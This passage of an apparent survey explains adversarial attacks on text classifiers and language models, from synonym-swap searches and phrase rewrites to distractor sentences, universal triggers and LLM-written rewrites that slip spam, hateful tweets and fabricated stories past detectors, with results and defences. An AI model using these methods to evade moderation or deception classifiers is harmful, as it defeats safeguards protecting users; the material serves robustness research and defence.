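Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.5 but its best synonym lowers the score by only 0.10, while another has a saliency of 0.1 and a synonym that lowers the score by 0.20. The denominator is the same for both, so we can compare 0.10 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.16 with 0.20 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.22. PWWS therefore replaces the second word before the first, whereas TextFooler would have started with the word of higher saliency. Saliencies mostly lie between 0 and 1, so the exponential can favour one word over another by a factor of at most about 2.7, and the drop in score from the actual replacement usually decides the order.

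On long film reviews, PWWS lowered the accuracy of a recurrent network from 84.86% to 2.00% while changing 3.38% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone lowered accuracy nearly as far, to 3.93%, but changed 4.68% of the words. The difference in words changed was larger for a convolutional network, another older type of model, where PWWS changed 3.81% and the saliency ranking changed 14.38%. Swapping in random synonyms lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 45.36%, but changed 22% of the words.

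News stories were harder to attack, and the convolutional network still labelled 56.72% of them correctly after PWWS had changed 16.76% of their words. Because dictionaries offer few synonyms, especially for names, PWWS also swaps a named entity, such as a city, for another of the same type that is common in texts with other labels. Moving an event to another city makes a news report false, even if its topic stays the same, though Ren and colleagues regard such swaps as a slight change in meaning.

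### Searching with a population

Two replacements that have little effect separately may change the label together, but a greedy search will miss them if it has already chosen a different replacement. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had already avoided this problem with a genetic algorithm, which keeps many versions of the text at once.

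The attack starts by making 60 copies of the text, each with one replaced word. To choose a replacement, the program takes up to eight of the word's neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings, keeps the four that a language model rates most plausible in context, and picks the one that most raises the score for the wrong label. It then scores all 60 versions. If none produces the wrong label, it keeps the best one and makes 59 new ones. For each new version, it randomly picks two existing versions, favouring those with high scores, and takes each word from one or the other. For example, "A drab film with a clumsy plot" and "A dull movie with a gawky plot" might produce "A drab movie with a gawky plot". The program then replaces one more word in each new version and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

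Alzantot and colleagues replaced words in film reviews with near-synonyms to try to change how a recurrent network classified the reviews. The attack succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version of the same replacement step succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words. The network's classification of one review changed from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive when "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot" and a few other words were swapped. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on inference between sentences, where it could edit only one sentence of about nine words.

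Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, used a different population method, particle swarm optimisation, which is modelled on flocking birds. Each of 60 "particles" is a version of the text. The program stores the best version each particle has reached and the best version overall. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the overall best. Early rounds favour the particle's own best, which spreads the swarm out, and later rounds favour the overall best, which makes it converge. The program also makes random replacements, but less often as more words change. The chance is 80% when a tenth of the words differ from the original and zero when half do.

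Zang and colleagues also changed the source of the words. They used HowNet, a database that labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if at least one sense of each has the same sememes. On short film reviews this gave an average of 10.97 candidates per word, compared with 3.08 from WordNet. To separate the two changes, the researchers crossed three word sources with three search methods. These are the attack success rates against BERT on short film reviews:

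| Source of words | Greedy search | Genetic search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours, checked by a language model | 56.2% | 66.2% | 74.4% |
| WordNet synonyms | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| Sememes | 74.8% | 74.4% | 91.2% |

The paper prints the same six numbers, across three datasets and two target models, for the two combinations with 74.4%, so one of those rows is probably a copying mistake. The other cells suggest that a better search and a larger supply of words both help, by similar amounts.

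A method can find more substitutes for a word if they need not be true synonyms. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet had none, while the sememe method found 63, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "chocolate". None of these would change a reader's view of the film, but a word like "popcorn" is not a synonym for "pie".

Population searches also need more queries. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports that, against BERT on long film reviews, the genetic attack averaged 6,493 queries per text and TextFooler averaged 1,134. The genetic attack would be expensive against a service that charges for each query, and hard to carry out against one that blocks users who send thousands of nearly identical queries.

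### Letting a language model propose the words

A list of synonyms gives the same replacements for a word in every sentence, even where they don't fit. "Broke" can be a synonym of "poor", but not in "The restaurant service was poor". In 2020 three groups used masked language models to choose replacements instead. These models learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. BERT is a masked language model, so researchers could use it to attack classifiers that were also built on it.

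In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out that the main risk is a replacement that fits the sentence but changes its meaning. If the program hides "good" in "the food was good", the language model may well suggest "bad". It learned which words are likely in a given place, and people write both sentences about as naturally. With "good" hidden, it has no information about which opinion the writer held. A part-of-speech filter does not help, since both words are adjectives. BAE takes the model's 50 best suggestions and keeps those for which the Universal Sentence Encoder scores the new text's similarity to the original at 0.8 or more, but that score may stay high when a single word changes in a long review.

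Li, Ma and colleagues' program, BERT-Attack, reduces the risk of changing a sentence's meaning by leaving the original word visible to BERT when it generates replacements. This makes "I like the cat" less likely to become "I like the dog". The researchers found that BERT still does not distinguish antonyms from synonyms, so they used a dictionary to remove antonyms for reviews. They did not do this for other tasks, although swapping "open" for "closed" in a news story can also reverse its meaning.

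BAE uses a masked language model to insert words as well as replace them. An insertion could turn "This film offers many delights" into "This lovely film offers many delights". On restaurant reviews, replacement alone lowered BERT's accuracy from 95% to 31%, while TextFooler lowered it to 27%. Replacing a word and also inserting one beside it lowered accuracy to 12%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacement alone is weaker because the attacking and attacked models started from the same parameters, so a word that one predicts is unlikely to change the other's answer.

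*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, which adds a third operation, merging two neighbouring words into one. At every position, CLARE tries replacing, inserting and merging, and keeps the option that most lowers the correct label's score. It then applies these changes one at a time, starting with the most effective, until the label changes. Like PWWS, it has an advantage over TextFooler because it tests the new word before choosing the position.

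The same researchers measured how much TextFooler depended on words that did not fit their context. Against BERT on news stories, TextFooler succeeded 56.1% of the time and added 1.43 grammatical errors per text. When they removed candidates that a language model found implausible in context, its success rate fell to 23.1%. CLARE succeeded 79.1% of the time, added 0.17 errors per text, and changed 6.1% of the words, compared with TextFooler's 23.3%. By these automatic measures, choosing words in context made the attack succeed more often, with fewer errors and fewer changed words.

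### What the old success rates can tell

The table shows the results on reviews that each attack's developers reported. Where they gave only accuracies, the success rate is calculated from the drop in accuracy.

| Attack | Target model | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Recurrent network | 97% | 14.7% |
| PWWS | Recurrent network | 98% | 3.4% |
| TextFooler | BERT | 85% | 6.1% |
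| Particle swarm with sememes | BERT | 99% | 3.7% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 87% | 4.4% |
| BAE, replacing and inserting | BERT | 81% | not given |
| CLARE | BERT | 80% | 10.3% |

CLARE's figures are for restaurant reviews and the others are for film reviews. The figures don't reliably rank the attacks, because each group trained its own target model, sampled its own texts and set its own constraints. Differences like these can greatly affect the results. On news texts, TextFooler succeeded against BERT about 87% of the time in tests by Jin and colleagues, but 56% of the time in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

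An attack's constraints can change its success rate as much as its algorithm does. Zang and colleagues loosened the genetic attack's limits on embedding distance and plausibility, and its success against BERT on short film reviews rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. But when people labeled samples of the altered reviews, the share that kept the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. If we multiply the success rate by that share, about 49% of attempts produced a genuine error under the strict limits and about 47% under the loose ones. The apparent gain of 17 points came entirely from reviews that people also read differently. Tightening TextFooler's limits cuts its success sharply.

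### Word swaps against large language models

All of these results are for classifiers trained on one dataset, such as film reviews. Many people now classify text by prompting a large language model, with no further training on the task. Such a model has processed far more text than BERT, so it is less likely to depend on a few words that happened to be common in one collection of negative reviews.

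Some evidence suggests that word swaps have become less effective since 2019, when they caused near-total failures. *JevAdvBench* (2026) tested Jev, a model that makes decisions and attaches a confidence to each. Classic edits, including synonym swaps and the search-based attacks that grew out of them, "barely move" its answers. The benchmark therefore concentrates on attackers who write the description of the situation that the model has to judge. Jev is only one specialised model, so the result may not apply to general chat models.

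Word substitution is also harder against a chat model because the model usually returns only its answer, while TextFooler needs a score after every deletion. Several attacks can still work from the label alone. SSPAttack first replaces enough words to change the label, then tries to bring the text back towards the original while keeping the wrong answer. TextHoaxer starts in the same way, then uses embeddings to find fewer replacements that are closer in meaning. Another method instructs the target model itself to swap words for synonyms, checks whether the new text fools it, and tries up to twenty times. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) compares all three with its own attack, CEAttack, which asks the model to state its confidence and uses the reply in place of the missing score.

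Attacks have improved most in how they produce altered text. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one language model writes the altered version, another checks that it is similar enough to the original, and the target is GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B. The attack had notable success on its first attempt, before any revision. Texts prepared with GPT-4o also consistently fooled Llama-3-70B. Because the attacking model can rephrase whole sentences, these results do not measure the effect of replacing single words, but they do show that a model that resists swaps from old synonym lists may still fail on well-written changes.

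The older figures retain some practical value because smaller classifiers are still around, such as the RoBERTa-based detector that Creanga and Dinu attacked in 2026.

### Training on the altered texts

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model, adds the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and trains the model again. Several of the groups that built attacks tried this, mostly with small gains.

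Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered film reviews to a training set of 25,000. The retrained model labelled nearly all of the altered reviews correctly, but the genetic attack worked as well as before on new reviews. Jin and colleagues had slightly more success with BERT. On short film reviews, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. On inference between sentences, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%.

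Zang and colleagues enlarged the training set by a tenth by adding 692 altered reviews. The success rate of their attack against a recurrent network then fell by 2.93 percentage points from 93.80%. It fell by 4.33 points when they added only altered reviews whose labels still matched how people read them. The difference makes sense because a review that has become positive but is still labeled "negative" trains the model on a wrong label.

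These gains are small partly because the attack comes after the retraining. The defender trains on a few hundred or a few thousand altered texts, and the attack then searches among all the versions of a new text for one that the retrained model still gets wrong. Training on HotFlip's letter changes helped more, but most stories remained vulnerable. Ren and colleagues, however, report that training on PWWS examples made their classifiers more robust, so the benefit probably varies with the attack and the model.

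### Proving that no swap works

In certified robustness, the defender fixes a list of permitted replacements for every word, then aims to prove that no combination of them can change the label a model gives a text. Trying all the combinations would take too long, so the proof relies on bounds.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation, which finds the lowest and highest value of each number in a word's embedding across the word and its permitted replacements. It then uses those ranges to compute the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce, through to the output. For a weighted sum y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the maximum uses the upper end of each range with a positive weight and the lower end of each range with a negative weight. The minimum uses the opposite ends.

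Here is a tiny invented case with one number per word. The text is "dull plot".

| Word | Permitted words and their values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| dull | boring −2.4, dull −2.0, drab −1.6 | −2.4 to −1.6 |
| plot | plot 0.2, story 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The first layer reverses the sign of the first number, giving a range of 1.6 to 2.4, and passes on the second unchanged. The output is the first result minus twice the second, and the label is "negative" if the output is above zero. The lowest output is 1.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is above zero, so the method has proved all six combinations safe without running the network on any of them. If the list also allowed "storyline" with a value of 0.9, the lowest output would be 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2 and the guarantee would fail. The failure would be correct in this case, because "drab storyline" does produce −0.2.

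Larger networks often fail the test even when no harmful combination exists, because the method treats every number as if it varied independently. Suppose a layer computes a = x and b = 1 − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The sum a + b is always 1, but because a and b can each range from 0 to 1, the method gives the sum a range of 0 to 2. Such errors grow from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* counters this by training the network to minimise the upper bound on its loss, which favours parameters that keep the ranges narrow.

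*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts with only the points that lie between permitted versions of the text, and applies intervals after that. This is tighter than starting with a separate range for each number in a word's embedding. If two permitted words have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), separate ranges also admit (1, 1), which is neither word nor anything between them. The method covers changed letters as well as synonyms, and the resulting classifiers were about as accurate on clean text as ordinary ones.

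Training for narrow ranges works for shallow networks but not for BERT. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to prove anything. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that interval methods also do not suit models that split words into pieces. A later type of certificate works with any model because it does not depend on the model's internal structure. SAFER, a method of this type, classifies many copies of a text with randomly chosen synonyms and takes the most common label. If that label has a large enough lead, no permitted set of swaps can change the result.

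In the 2022 comparison, SAFER's random synonyms lowered its accuracy on clean text from 96% to 82% as its robustness rose, because its network of permitted swaps connected many words with unrelated meanings. The causal-intervention method could guarantee the correct label for 76.45% of long film reviews and 90.58% of restaurant reviews, about seven points more than the next best method in each case. *S-GBT* (2026) develops another kind of bound for word substitution.

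As with the guarantee that *Robust Encodings* gives for typos, a figure like 76.45% holds against every search method, but only for changes on the defender's list. It doesn't cover synonyms missing from that list, or CLARE's insertions and merged words. A longer list covers more attacks but widens the ranges, so the method can certify fewer texts.

The list can also contain swaps that should change the answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise that a kid in a red hat is running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, because the kid may be a boy. If the list treats "kid" and "girl" as interchangeable, a model with a guarantee for that text must give both sentences the same label, so one label will be wrong.

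## How do rewritten phrases and added sentences mislead a model?

An attacker can get around a guarantee against word swaps by rewriting a whole phrase or adding a sentence. A rewrite removes some of the original wording and may lose part of the meaning. An added sentence leaves the original wording intact, so the correct answer stays the same if the addition is irrelevant to the question. However, a reader may wonder why the sentence is there.

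### Changing a sentence's structure

A classifier can fail on familiar content when the sentence has an unfamiliar structure. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduces SCPN, a program that rewrites a sentence to fit a structure the attacker chooses.

Training the network required many pairs of sentences with the same meaning and different structures. The training data contained more than 50 million pairs, each made up of an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart back into English. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, labelled the structure of every sentence. The network then learned to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the structure of the second.

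In an attack, the user supplies only a template, which is the top two levels of a sentence's grammatical tree. The template of "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full tree, and SCPN writes a sentence to fit it. A template starting with a subordinate clause turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". A question template produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?", which has a different meaning. To catch such failures, the program discards outputs that share too few word sequences with the original or whose embeddings are too far from the original's.

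Iyyer and colleagues attacked recurrent networks for sentiment analysis of film reviews and for inference between sentences. They tried ten random templates per sentence and counted the attack as a success if at least one paraphrase changed a correct answer to a wrong one. SCPN succeeded on many more examples than did ten paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Czech and back. Back-translation mostly swaps words, and 28.7% of its outputs had the same template as the original, so SCPN's changes to sentence structure probably caused many of the errors. Adding SCPN's paraphrases to the training data made the classifiers more robust without lowering their accuracy on the original tests.

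Crowd workers also rated 100 of SCPN's paraphrases, three times each. They judged 62.3% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases at all. Back-translation did about as well, with 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. These rates are for single outputs, but the attack can try ten paraphrases of each sentence. If each output had an independent 18.3% chance of losing the meaning, the chance that at least one of the ten would lose it is 1 − 0.817¹⁰, or about 87%. A paraphrase with a different meaning is also more likely to change the classifier's answer, so the successful attacks may contain more bad paraphrases than the rated sample.

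### Rules that apply to many questions

Checking every paraphrase by hand is slow. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin looked for small rewriting rules that a person could check once and then apply to thousands of inputs.

Suppose a model correctly answers "What is the longest river in France?" but gets the question wrong when it begins "What's". The program finds the smallest edit, which changes "What is" to "What's". It then replaces "What" with its part of speech, which gives a broader rule that also turns "Who is" into "Who's". It applies the rule to every question in a test set, drops the rule if too many of the results score as different in meaning, and counts how many answers change. People review the surviving rules and reject any that alter the meaning.

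This rule changed about 1% of a reading-comprehension model's answers, and doubling the question mark changed about 3%. These rates are far lower than those of attacks that search for a separate alteration for each text. But ordinary users write contractions all the time, and hardly anyone would dispute that a contraction keeps the meaning. The program's rules also caused about four times as many errors as rules that experts wrote.

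### Rewriting one phrase at a time

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, developed PLAT, an attack that falls between word swaps and full paraphrase. A parser lists the phrases in the text, leaving out any whose grammatical tree is more than four levels deep. PLAT ranks these phrases much as earlier attacks rank words, by masking each one and measuring how far the target model's score for the correct label drops. Starting with the most important, it replaces a phrase with a single blank. BART, a language model trained to fill gaps of any length, proposes 5,000 fillings based on the surrounding text, each at most three tokens longer than the original phrase.

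The next step checks the label. Lei and colleagues trained another language model on texts marked with their labels, so that it could estimate how likely a phrase is in, for example, a negative or a positive review. Let y be the correct label. For a filling b, the likelihood L(b, y) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens in texts with label y. PLAT computes the ratio

R = L(b, y) / max L(b, y′)

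where the maximum is over all the other labels y′, and rejects b if R is below 1. From the remaining fillings, it chooses the one that most lowers the target's score for the correct label. If the label has not changed, it moves on to another phrase, for up to 11 rounds.

In an invented example, the target model scores the review "We waited an hour and the soup was cold" as 0.94 negative. Masking "cold" lowers that score to 0.52, a bigger drop than masking any other phrase causes, so PLAT starts with "cold".

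| Filling | Likelihood in negative reviews | Likelihood in positive reviews | R | Target's negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.02 | rejected |
| barely lukewarm | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.58 |
| not very warm | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.44 |

PLAT picks "not very warm", which changes the model's label to positive, although people would still read the review as a complaint. The check doesn't compare the new phrase with the old one, so "overpriced" would probably pass too because it is common in negative reviews, even though it would change the complaint.

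Lei and colleagues compared PLAT with four other attacks on a BERT classifier. MAYA swaps words and paraphrases phrases without regard to the surrounding text. StyleAdv rewrites the whole text in the style of tweets, the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare or song lyrics. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so high values suggest odd wording. The figures below are for news stories, whose perplexity was 62.8 before the attacks.

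| Attack | Attack success rate | Share of words edited | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (words) | 65.5% | 29% | 339.0 |
| CLARE (words) | 68.0% | 9% | 97.2 |
| MAYA (words and phrases) | 94.2% | 64% | 168.6 |
| StyleAdv (whole text) | 79.6% | 97% | 111.3 |
| PLAT (phrases) | 95.7% | 34% | 80.3 |

On restaurant reviews, PLAT succeeded 98.4% of the time and edited 17% of the words. It targeted noun phrases most often on every dataset. The attack is slow, taking about a minute or more per text on the researchers' hardware.

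Six people rated each of 100 successful attacks on restaurant reviews. They judged that 77.1% of PLAT's rewrites kept the original sentiment, compared with 53.5% for MAYA and 49.8% for CLARE. If we multiply these shares by the success rates, about 76% of PLAT's attempts caused genuine errors, compared with 52% of MAYA's. But only 39.8% of PLAT's rewrites and 33.3% of CLARE's kept the original meaning. You'd expect PLAT's rewrites to keep the sentiment more often than the meaning if its check covers only the label.

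In one printed example, CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared" in a review's description of food quality. In another, it changed "I love this place" to "I hate this place", while PLAT wrote "I can't recommend Aptopia enough". The idiom is high praise, but it contains the words "can't recommend", which may be why the classifier labelled the review negative. Nothing else in the review explains what Aptopia is.

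Training a BERT model against word-level attacks did not stop PLAT. The training cut TextFooler's success rate on restaurant reviews from 94.5% to 64.2%, but PLAT's stayed above 98%, although PLAT had to edit 28% of the words instead of 17%. The human ratings cover only attacks on the undefended model, so it is unclear how many of these heavier rewrites kept their original label.

### Adding a sentence that should not matter

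Reading-comprehension models answer questions about a passage, often by copying a few words from it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added sentences that seemed to answer the question but were about something else.

In one example, the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. The attack first changes names and numbers in the question, replacing 38 with 37 and "Super Bowl XXXIII" with "Champ Bowl XXXIV". It then picks a false answer of the same type as the real one, here another man's name. Hand-written rules combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement, and crowd workers correct the grammar. The result was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." When this sentence was at the end of the passage, the model answered "Jeff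 Dean".

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models and found that the attack lowered their average F1 score from 75 to 36. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. A second version of the attack, which added strings of words that did not have to be grammatical, lowered the average of four models to 7. People's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the researchers added one grammatical sentence without choosing it to fool a particular model. The added sentence had therefore not changed the correct answer. The models were misled because they relied on matching words instead of checking, as people did, which game the sentence was about.

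These sentences had to be written for one question at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for a short string that would mislead a model when placed before any text. Their program starts with a few arbitrary tokens and uses gradients to choose replacements, as HotFlip does, but it adds up the effect over many texts. On sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, such triggers cut one model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Many triggers were meaningless strings that a reader would notice at once.

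An ordinary sentence can also mislead a model on many different problems. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), by Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. To save money, the researchers first searched for misleading additions on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. One language model proposed additions to mathematics problems, and another checked whether V3's answers were wrong. They then tried the successful additions on DeepSeek R1 and on a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

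One addition, the remark that cats sleep most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. When the attacker could use any of three such additions, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the smaller model's from 2.83% to 8%. R1 still solved about 95% of the problems, so its accuracy fell much less than in Jia and Liang's tests. Another addition was a question about whether the answer could be around 175. A person might take that as a hint, so unlike the fact about cats, it is not irrelevant. R1 dates from January 2025, and its error rates may not apply to the reasoning models of late 2026.

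### When a language model writes the alteration

PLAT and SCPN use language models to fill a gap or fit a template. A larger model can instead follow an instruction such as "rewrite this message so that it no longer looks like spam". The attacker needs no list of synonyms or templates, and can change the order, tone and content of a text at once. The checks on meaning are harder to apply, because a good rewrite may share few words with the original.

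An attacker can also let a model write new text without submitting anything to the target first. Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, keep the first half of a text and have GPT-2 write a new second half. They train a substitute classifier on a different dataset for the same task. Before GPT-2 picks each token, the program uses the substitute's gradient to push GPT-2's internal state, in ten small steps, towards words that should cause an error. It then combines the token probabilities of the steered and the ordinary GPT-2 in order to keep the text fluent:

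p ∝ p_ordinary^0.03 × p_steered^0.97

The exponents give the ordinary model very little weight. If the ordinary model assigns 0.5 to a token and the steered model assigns it 0.01, the product is only about 0.011.

The attack submits a single text. It succeeded 54.6% and 43.3% of the time on two datasets for detecting sensitive information, but only 5.1% and 0.7% of the time on two spam datasets. TextFooler's success rate was zero on all four, but Na and colleagues limited it to ten queries per text, far fewer than it normally uses. Because half of the text is new, a changed label is weaker evidence of an error than after a synonym swap. If GPT-2 drops the sensitive information from the second half, the new label may be correct.

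*From Insight to Exploit* adds an explanation step before the rewriting. In its "dynamic" attack, one model takes five roles with different prompts:

- the target classifies the text, for example as spam;
- a second prompt asks for the reasons behind that label;
- a third turns the reasons into instructions for a rewrite;
- a fourth writes the new text;
- a fifth scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10.

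An attempt succeeds if the label changes and the similarity score is at least 7 for GPT-4o or 6 for Llama-3-70B. Otherwise, the program feeds the result back and tries again, for up to eight rounds. A cheaper "static" version leaves out the reasons and tailored instructions. On GPT-4o, it cost about one and a half cents per text, compared with about seven cents for the dynamic version.

The researchers started with 100 harmful texts for each task, or 300 for the second spam collection, and attacked those that the target had classified correctly. The attack success rates were:

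| Task | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

For comparison, they ran PromptAttack, an older method that tells a language model to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase, without tailoring the changes to the text. Its success rate never exceeded 1.2% on either model.

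Many of the successes in the table may not be classifier errors, though. The highest rates for GPT-4o are for hateful tweets, and in a printed example the instruction for the rewrite was to remove any hateful or offensive language. The original tweet rated a woman out of ten and insulted her. The rewrite kept the rating but replaced the insult with "this person". A classifier that labels the rewrite inoffensive may well be right. The researchers acknowledge that their rewritten comments seemed less aggressive, and that whether they were still offensive often depended on context. In an example from the political claims, a false statement that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became a statement that he had supported it, which is a different claim that someone would have to check separately.

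The spam results are more convincing because the spammer's aim does not depend on particular words. One message urged the reader to call a number for a customer service announcement. The rewrite mentioned changes to a billing process and asked the reader to call the same number, so the message was different but still spam. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave this pair a cosine similarity of only 0.29, but gave 0.82 to two sentences calling a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", so the researchers used a language model to score similarity. This scoring was also unreliable, because Llama-3-70B gave high scores to static rewrites of spam that were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Llama's higher static rates on spam are therefore doubtful.

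One possible defence is to have a language model paraphrase every incoming text before classifying it. This corrected GPT-4o's answer for 21.6% of the dynamic attacks on spam text messages, but for only 2.2% of those on hateful tweets. Models trained to avoid offensive language tend to remove it when they paraphrase, so the defence can make hateful tweets even harder to detect.

### People and a model rewriting the same statements

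Rewording a lie does not make it true as long as the events in it stay the same, so the correct label is more secure for deception than for offensive tweets. This makes deception a useful test case. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared people and Llama 3.3 as attackers on a classifier that separates true personal stories from made-up ones.

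The stories came from an earlier study in which some participants described real events and others invented stories from short summaries of those events. The classifier, a version of the language model ModernBERT, was right 78% of the time. Pfründer and colleagues used only stories that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. Each attacker had up to ten attempts to reverse the label of one story and received the classifier's label and confidence after each. The human and model attackers had the same instructions, which were to keep the meaning, write naturally and grammatically, and stay within 20 words of the original length.

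| Aim of the rewrite | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a made-up story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look made up | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People fooled the classifier about half the time, both when making false stories seem true and when making true stories seem false. Llama 3.3 was better at making false stories seem true but almost always failed at the reverse. People adapted their wording to the goal, using fewer words about thinking to make a story seem true and more to make it seem false. Llama used fewer of these words in both cases and always moved the text towards what the classifier treated as truthful.

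In a control experiment, the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the stories once, without mentioning deception, and 35.4% of the made-up stories passed as true. With the adversarial instruction, 53.8% passed on the first attempt. About two-thirds of the first-attempt success therefore came from paraphrasing alone. Someone who used a chatbot to tidy up a written statement could change the classifier's result by accident.

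Llama's 90.6% also overstates the damage in one respect. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random true story as more truthful than a random made-up one. It was 0.86 before the attacks, 0.77 after Llama's and 0.59 after people's. Llama's attacks made nearly every story look more truthful, so the true stories still mostly ranked above the made-up ones. A defender who knew that Llama had altered the texts could recover some accuracy by requiring a higher score before accepting a story as true. This would help much less against people's attacks, which disrupted the ranking more.

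To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, the researchers asked 349 other people to rate how realistically a text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original, on a scale from 1 to 5. Original stories averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and people's rewrites 3.15. Before calculating the success rates, the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, but they removed none of Llama's for low ratings. The ratings suggest that Llama kept the main events, but the summaries leave out most details, so a rewrite could change those without losing points.

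The results also depend on a single classifier. It was 51% to 59% accurate on four other collections of true and deceptive texts, little better than guessing. It had probably learned habits of wording in one set of stories more than general signs of lying, so another classifier might be vulnerable to different changes.

### Fluency and suspicion

Researchers often describe fluent rewrites as natural or subtle, but in these studies they only assume that readers won't notice the changes. Showing this would require measuring how often readers suspect both altered and unaltered texts. Iyyer and colleagues instead asked raters whether a sentence was a grammatical paraphrase of another sentence they were shown. Lei and colleagues asked which of two attacks read better, and preferences were about even, at 33.1% for PLAT and 34.6% for CLARE. Neither result shows how the rewrites compare with unaltered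 text. *From Insight to Exploit* relies on language-model scores and the researchers' own inspection.

Pfründer and colleagues list avoiding suspicion among the usual requirements for an attack on text, but their raters judged only how well each story fitted its summary. Readers might notice how Llama's rewrites differed from the originals. The rewrites had four or five fewer sentences on average and scored seven to nine school grades higher on a standard readability formula, while people's rewrites scored two to four grades higher. Llama's style may look strange in a casual story about breakfast with a niece, but a reader who has never seen the original may take it for careful writing.

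## Do the altered texts still mean the same thing?

An attack success rate measures how often a model changes its answer, but a change is an error only if the correct answer stayed the same. If an attack turns a complaint into praise, a classifier that relabels it "positive" is correct.

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label that people give it. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* reports that 93% of the film reviews that TextFooler altered to fool a classifier kept their sentiment. But Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning. These figures can both be right, because readers judged whole reviews in the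 first study and single replaced words in the second.

### Asking readers about the changes

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. For each attack and dataset, they randomly chose 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each from crowd workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the changed characters highlighted, and rated the claim that the changes preserve the original meaning from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the pass mark.

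TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The genetic attack requires replacement words to be closer to the originals, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75 instead of TextFooler's 0.5. But only TextFooler compares sentence embeddings, and Morris and colleagues suspect that this explains its higher score. TextFooler still made some bad swaps. In one review, "surprisingly romantic ride" became "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and in another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals".

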